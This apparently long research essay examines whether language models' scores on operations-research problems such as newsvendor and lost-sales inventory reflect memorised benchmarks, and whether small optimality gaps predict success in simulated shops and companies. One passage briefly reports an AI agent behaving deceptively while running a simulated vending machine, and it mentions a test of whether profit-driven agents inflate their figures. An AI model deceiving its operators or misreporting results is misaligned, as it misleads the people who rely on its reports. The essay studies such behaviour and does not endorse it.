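The new stock problems were 42 lost-sales instances, 30 with fixed delivery delays and 12 with random ones. Their values for average demand and the cost of a lost sale were new but lay inside the broad ranges given in the prompt, so they tested new cases of the kind the algorithms were written for. GPT-5.6 Sol's algorithms had lower costs than the best tuned standard rule on all 42. Claude Fable 5's had lower costs than that rule on all 12 instances with random delays but only 13 of the 30 with fixed delays, and GPT-5.4's were slightly worse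 than the rule on most instances.

On the new instances, GPT-5.1's algorithm for fixed delays cost 98% more than the best rule on average, a much larger gap than on the published instances. Higher demand is a simpler explanation than contamination, though contamination would produce the same pattern. On the published instances with an eight-period delay, the algorithm's gap grew from 18% when average demand was 5 units to 49% when it was 25, and many of the new instances had average demands of 35 or 50.

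For the task of choosing which products to offer, Baek generated 64 problems without the two-type pattern and 24 problems of a second kind. The algorithms from all four models matched the comparison method on every one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5.1's algorithm had missed the best range in some of the published problems, so the new ones were probably easier. Baek also notes that a simple search solves the 64 problems, and that the comparison method for the other 24 is only a good heuristic.

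The check doesn't cover queueing networks or the policies that models produced for single instances. Contamination is less of a worry for those policies than for a quiz, because Baek runs each policy instead of comparing a number with an answer key. For example, knowing that the lowest cost in a published instance is 4.73 doesn't tell a model how much to order when three deliveries are on their way. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 33 minutes of computing time per problem on the 19 lost-sales problems with fixed delays. Its policies for long delays became worse than the standard rules when Baek took away the code tool, which a model that had memorized the policies would not have needed.

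The model drew on what it had read. The published summaries of its reasoning on lost sales, from before it wrote any code for its final answer, refer to what the "literature suggests" about different ordering rules.

#### Adding a web search

Baek also gave GPT-5.6 Sol unlimited web search on four classes of problems, and the results hardly changed. On lost-sales problems, its algorithm beat the best published methods by an average of 1.26% with search and 1.27% without it.

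But the model never used the tool on two of the four classes, including lost sales, so those runs repeat the original test. On each of the other two, it searched once, at the start, and opened well-known papers on the problem. Baek concludes that lack of access to the literature was not what limited the model, but warns that this conclusion rests on one model and one algorithm per class. The model may not need the literature, or it may already know it, and this result can't distinguish the two.

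### How much contamination do researchers find?

Evidence from other benchmarks is mixed. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested 20 benchmarks for leaks. Some base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, produced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. A model built on one of these can therefore be contaminated even if its developers' own training data are clean.

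*QEDBENCH* (2026) found almost no benefit from contamination in university-level proofs. An AI search agent looked online for solutions to 272 problems and gave a confident verdict on 214, finding solutions to 88 and none for the other 126. On a scale from 0 to 1, five models scored an average of only 0.017 higher on problems with a solution online, and the difference was not significant for any of them. With only 214 problems, the study could have missed a real advantage of a few hundredths.

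Partial recall also helps a model less with proofs, because an expert checks whether the whole argument is valid. The answer to a newsvendor problem is a single number, so a model needs to remember very little to get it right.

OR has its own benchmarks for turning a written description into a mathematical model, and they have similar weaknesses. *NLData2Opt* (2026) adapts problems from older sets, moves the data out of the description and adds misleading details. Current models had only limited success on it. The paper still can't rule out that some of the original problems were in the models' training data.

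The answers in these benchmarks are often unreliable too. In *OptiMind* (2025), OR faculty and doctoral students spent a month checking test problems and found errors in 50% of those from IndustryOR and 41% of those from OptMATH, including missing data, ambiguous descriptions and wrong solutions. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) reports error rates of at least 54% for IndustryOR and at least 26% for the simpler NL4Opt. When the answer key is wrong, a model that has memorized it gets credit for the wrong answer, while a model that solves the problem correctly loses marks. If a fifth of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 80%, so a score of 95% is a warning sign of contamination.

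### Copying the people in the experiments

Zhang and colleagues wanted models to behave like people. They gave 11 models the tasks from nine published operations experiments, keeping the original instructions as far as possible, and checked whether the models' answers led to the same conclusions. The concern here would be that a model might repeat human results it had seen in the published studies, rather than a memorized optimal answer. The paper's main text reports no test of whether the models had seen the studies.

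Nine of the 11 models reproduced both newsvendor errors, and all 11 reproduced the result of the forecasting experiment by Kremer and colleagues. But the models' numbers in the forecasting experiment differ from people's, and they should be similar if the models were copying. This table shows how much of the latest forecast error each group built into its next forecast.

| Who forecasts | Stable demand | Changing demand |
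|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

All three models overreacted when demand was stable and underreacted when it was changing, so they count as reproducing the human result. But GPT-4 hardly overreacted when demand was stable, and it underreacted far more than people did when demand was changing.

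No model reproduced both findings of the queueing experiment, in which customers can judge a product by how many others are waiting for it. When some customers knew the quality, GPT-4's uninformed customers became much less willing to buy after a short wait, as the researchers predicted, but did not treat a long wait as a sign of quality. DeepSeek-V3's uninformed customers treated a long wait as a sign of quality but did not become much less willing to buy after a short one. A model that remembered the paper's conclusions should have produced both effects.

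The models also failed to reproduce the spread of people's answers. People's orders for the cheap newsvendor product range widely, while those of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4 and the largest Qwen and LLaMA models cluster on a few values. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the models' answers and people's as the average distance that the answers in one set would have to move to match the other. For LLaMA-70B, differences in spread accounted for more than 70% of the gap in four of the nine experiments, including the newsvendor.

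Turning up the randomness in a model's word choice widened the spread of its answers and brought it closer to the spread of people's answers. Across the experiments, tuning such settings cut the gap between one Qwen model and people by 12% to 76%. A humanlike spread is therefore poor evidence of humanlike thinking, since a tester can produce one by adding randomness.

Few studies check whether a model can predict behaviour that it can't have read about. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review in which only one of 53 studies compared models with people on new scenarios. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) sorted published experiments by year. GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, predicted the results of papers from 2024 more accurately than those from any other year. This is some evidence that the model wasn't relying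 on memory, but many papers circulate as drafts for years before they are published, so it may have seen some of the 2024 results.

The version in which the newsvendor can buy missing units from a neighbour for 5 would be a sharper test. A model that works the problem out would order 120, while one that repeats the published solution would order 225 and one that repeats the students' average would order 177. A model that starts from average demand and adjusts too little, as people seem to, would order between 120 and 150.

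## Does a small gap from the optimum show that an agent would manage well?

An agent that finds the best order in an unpublished newsvendor problem has probably worked it out. That is good evidence that it can weigh a stated cost against a stated benefit, but much weaker evidence that it could run the shop. No study has properly tested whether the gap from a proved optimum predicts how well an agent runs a business, and the closest attempt found almost no connection between performance in a classic ordering game and performance in a business simulator.

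### Why the gap might predict good management

A large part of a manager's job is committing money before knowing the outcome. The textbook problems keep that decision and remove everything else, so a bad result can't come from a poor location or a hostile supplier. Everyone is also judged by the same standard, and each error can be measured in lost profit.

Most other tests of business skill need a judge. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) had one language model interview another about business cases and a language model grade its advice. In an audit of 20 cases, human graders gave lower marks than the model did, especially for quantitative reasoning. A newsvendor score avoids this problem because it is calculated against a known optimum.

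Among people, a narrow test of this kind predicts good management. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each manager to several teams to separate the manager's contribution from the team's skill. Skill at economic decisions strongly predicted that contribution, while demographic characteristics did not. One of the researchers described this skill to the Harvard Gazette (2024) as the ability to allocate resources effectively. Weidmann and colleagues also found that the skills of store managers at a large retailer predicted sales. A one-standard-deviation increase in manager quality raised a store's annual sales by $4.1 million, or 25%.

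The result may not carry over to language models. A person who does well on such a test can usually also read a supplier's email and remember what is on order. A two-line program can get a perfect score on the newsvendor problem by applying the critical fractile, but it can do nothing else. A language model's abilities can be almost as uneven, so its score is weaker evidence of its other skills than a person's would be.

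### What the tester supplies and a manager must find

In a textbook problem, the tester supplies the objective, the demand distribution and the constraints. A manager has to find all three.

Futurism describes a real kiosk in a newspaper's offices, where one AI agent ran the shop and another acted as chief executive. They started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and lost the money. A better formula for order quantities would not have helped, because the agents' mistake was in choosing what to buy.

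The demand distribution is just as hard to find, and it changes. Ordering rules can do badly when demand shifts, as Baek and colleagues found with InventoryBench. Someone also has to ask what the constraints are. In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), a language model questions a manager about the stock problem before a solver computes the policy. According to the same paper, a tight limit on order size pushes optimal and simple policies toward the same result. A small gap can therefore mean that the problem made it hard to do much worse than the optimum.

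A good manager also turns down some profitable actions. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 misbehaved while running a simulated vending machine, a step back toward the deceptive conduct of some earlier Claude models. An agent solving a newsvendor problem has nobody to deceive, so a perfect score is not evidence of honesty. Profit in a simulation isn't either, because deceit can raise it. For this reason, *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate test of whether agents with profit targets inflate their figures.

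### Caution, doubt or error?

An agent may miss the optimum because it suspects that the owner minds empty shelves more than the stated goal implies, or that demand is less regular than the prompt describes. Acting on either suspicion could be good management in a real shop, but here it would lower the agent's score.

If an agent's orders reflect a genuine suspicion, that suspicion should explain its orders at every cost. GPT-4o's average newsvendor orders were 176 at a cost of 3 and 169 at a cost of 9, and neither of the following suspicions explains both on its own. If GPT-4o had privately added a penalty for each unserved customer, the order of 169 would imply a penalty of about 8.6 francs, but the order of 176 would imply one of about −4.7, which is a reward for turning customers away. If it had distrusted the demand figures instead, both orders could be optimal only if demand fell between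 169 and 176 on half of all days, which nobody would conclude from a prompt that gives a range of 1 to 300.

A mixture of the two still could, so the tester has to measure the agent's beliefs separately. The tester could ask the agent before each order how likely demand is to exceed 75, 150 and 225 units, and then calculate the best order for those beliefs. If an agent repeats the prompt's probabilities and then orders 169 at a cost of 9, doubt about demand doesn't explain its order.

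The tester can also try to remove the reasons for doubt and caution:

- To test for doubt, add 1,000 days of past sales that match the stated distribution. An agent that distrusted the numbers should move toward the best order, while one that can't do the calculation should not.
- To test for caution, state that unserved customers cost nothing beyond the lost sale and that only average profit over thousands of days matters.

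Extra text might simply prompt the agent to think harder, so a control group should get equally long text that is irrelevant.

Deb and Krishnan (2026) built part of this experiment in *STOCKTAKE*. An agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as congestion at the port and the health of a supplier, affect its costs. Each week the agent writes down what it thinks is happening and then orders stock, and a separate model checks whether the agent named the real problems. The four models tested as agents each named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually in the week they began.

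The quality of their orders varied far more. On a scale where 0 is a base-stock rule that ignores every warning sign and 1 is a reference policy that reads the same weekly data as the agent, GPT-5.4 scored 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5 0.49, Grok 4.5 −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro −0.23. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly wrote that the port was congested. It then counted 104 units in transit as available to meet demand, although many were stuck behind the congestion, and ordered nothing while its shelf was empty. Uncertainty about the port can't excuse that decision, because the agent had already identified the congestion.

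The reference policy uses the true probability that each problem will start or end, while the agents get only a description in words, so part of their shortfall still comes from missing information. The policy is not a proved optimum, and 33 of the 196 scored runs beat it.

### A simulated supermarket

Pan and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and ease of evaluation, since simplifying a business for a test removes much of what makes it difficult. In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose realism. Their agent runs one supermarket for 180 days, with products and sales patterns taken from the records of Dominick's, a real grocery chain. It starts with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent, so a store that sold nothing would run out of money after 50 days.

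The agent chooses which 40 of 96 products to stock, sets their prices and orders each one from any of five suppliers, which differ in price, quality and delivery time. Stock expires. Poor suppliers lead to returns and bad reviews, and bad reviews reduce later sales. The agent also gets 20 news items a day, about 90% of which don't affect the store. It never sees the demand model or the suppliers' quality scores, and has to infer both from sales, returns and reviews.

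The researchers tested seven models with up to three ways of organising the agent's reasoning, and for each model kept the run in which its store lasted longest. The comparison policy is a program that has access to some of the hidden information.

| Who runs the store | Days survived | Final net worth | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison policy | 180 | 131,510 | 267,998 |
| GPT-5.5 | 180 | 24,351 | 136,405 |
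| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 180 | 10,121 | 164,417 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 130 | 792 | 86,214 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 | −398 | 23,521 |
| Qwen3.5 | 71 | 1,183 | 35,622 |
| GLM-5.1 | 60 | −2,134 | 7,016 |
| Grok-4.3 | 58 | 828 | 11,305 |

Only two models survived, and both ended with less than the 30,000 they started with. GPT-5.5, the best, finished with less than a fifth of the comparison policy's net worth. Since these are selected runs, a typical run was probably worse.

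GPT-5.5 had checked everything relevant before 97% of its orders and price changes, yet its prices were on average 18% away from the most profitable ones in the store's records, so failing to look up information was not its main problem. Across all the models, 56% of order lines went to the cheapest supplier and 22% to the best one. The models also neglected most of the store, placing orders or changing prices for between one and eight products a day, while the comparison policy did so for 38. A newsvendor problem has a single product, so it can't reveal this neglect.

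#### Why the comparison policy is a weaker standard

Zhang and colleagues call their comparison policy an oracle, but they state in the appendix that it is not optimal. It is a hand-written rule that stocks the two products with the best past profits in each category and always buys from the highest-quality supplier. They chose how much it reorders by trying several settings in the same simulated store.

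This makes the gap hard to interpret. A better manager might earn more than 131,510, so the true gap could be larger. But the rule uses each supplier's quality score and the effect of each news item, which the agents never see. Without that information, even a perfect manager might earn less than 131,510, so the true gap could be smaller. Nobody knows which effect is bigger. If the benchmark were a proved optimum for the agent's own information, the whole shortfall would be avoidable on average. GPT-5.5's shortfall of 107,159 instead depends on its mistakes, the value of the hidden information and the weaknesses of the rule.

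The supplier figures have a similar problem. The comparison policy is designed to choose the best-quality supplier, which isn't necessarily the most profitable one.

### Has anyone tested the link?

*EnterpriseBench* comes closest. Yang and colleagues gave the same models finance questions, the Beer Distribution Game and a simulated project business. In the Beer Game, the agent played the retailer for 25 periods. In the business, it chose the workforce size, the risk level and which projects to accept. They tried nine ways of building an agent around each of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, such as adding a memory or having several copies debate.

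Yang and colleagues conclude that success on the questions doesn't reliably carry over to the interactive tasks. Performance also carried over little between the two simulations. The rank correlation calculated from their tables is 0.16 for the nine DeepSeek-V3 agents and 0.05 for the nine GPT-4.1 agents, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On average, GPT-4.1's agents had 23% higher costs in the Beer Game than DeepSeek-V3's but earned 8% more in the business simulation.

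This is only weak evidence against a link. Random variation in either score pulls a correlation toward zero, and nine agents per model is a small sample. This version of the Beer Game has no proved optimum, because demand shifts and the other firms follow rules that the agent doesn't know. The simulated business also doesn't test management over time, since the agent submits one plan at the start and can't revise it.

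Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, allow an indirect comparison. Both were almost exactly optimal on Baek's small queueing problems. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), 16 models ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Claude Fable 5 went bankrupt in one of its three runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in two. Their best runs ended with $12.6 million and $11.3 million, the two highest of any model, but a simple rule with tuned settings made $15.8 million.

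These results fit almost any view of the link between textbook skill and managing well. The two models may have done better than the rest because textbook skill matters or because they are more capable in general. Both have almost perfect textbook scores, so those scores can't explain any difference between them. Baek's models also solved the problems with code rather than acting step by step.

The simulations don't agree with one another either, so no textbook score could predict success in all of them. In *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), seven models ran an online clothes shop in 11 scenarios of 30 to 45 days. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first, although it went bankrupt in all three of its *CEO-BENCH* runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol came sixth. Comparisons with humans also differ. Experts scored 0.708 in *StoreBench*, barely above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 0.700, while in *MerchantBench* (2026),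 another simulated online shop, the best model ended with only 27.3% of the average human participant's net assets.

Results are steadier within one business. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also ran their shop for a simulated year. The order of the agents changed, and they report that the short-run ranking did not carry over, but the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.75, even though the agents used different software for the longer one. Software can affect results a great deal. In *CEO-BENCH*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse when they ran in their companies' own coding tools instead of the researchers' simple agent software.

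A proper test would have a dozen or more models make decisions in fresh textbook problems at several costs, then run at least two simulated businesses with the same software. It should also score each model's general ability, because better models will probably do better at everything. The gap from the optimum on the textbook problems is useful only if it predicts profit more accurately than general ability alone.
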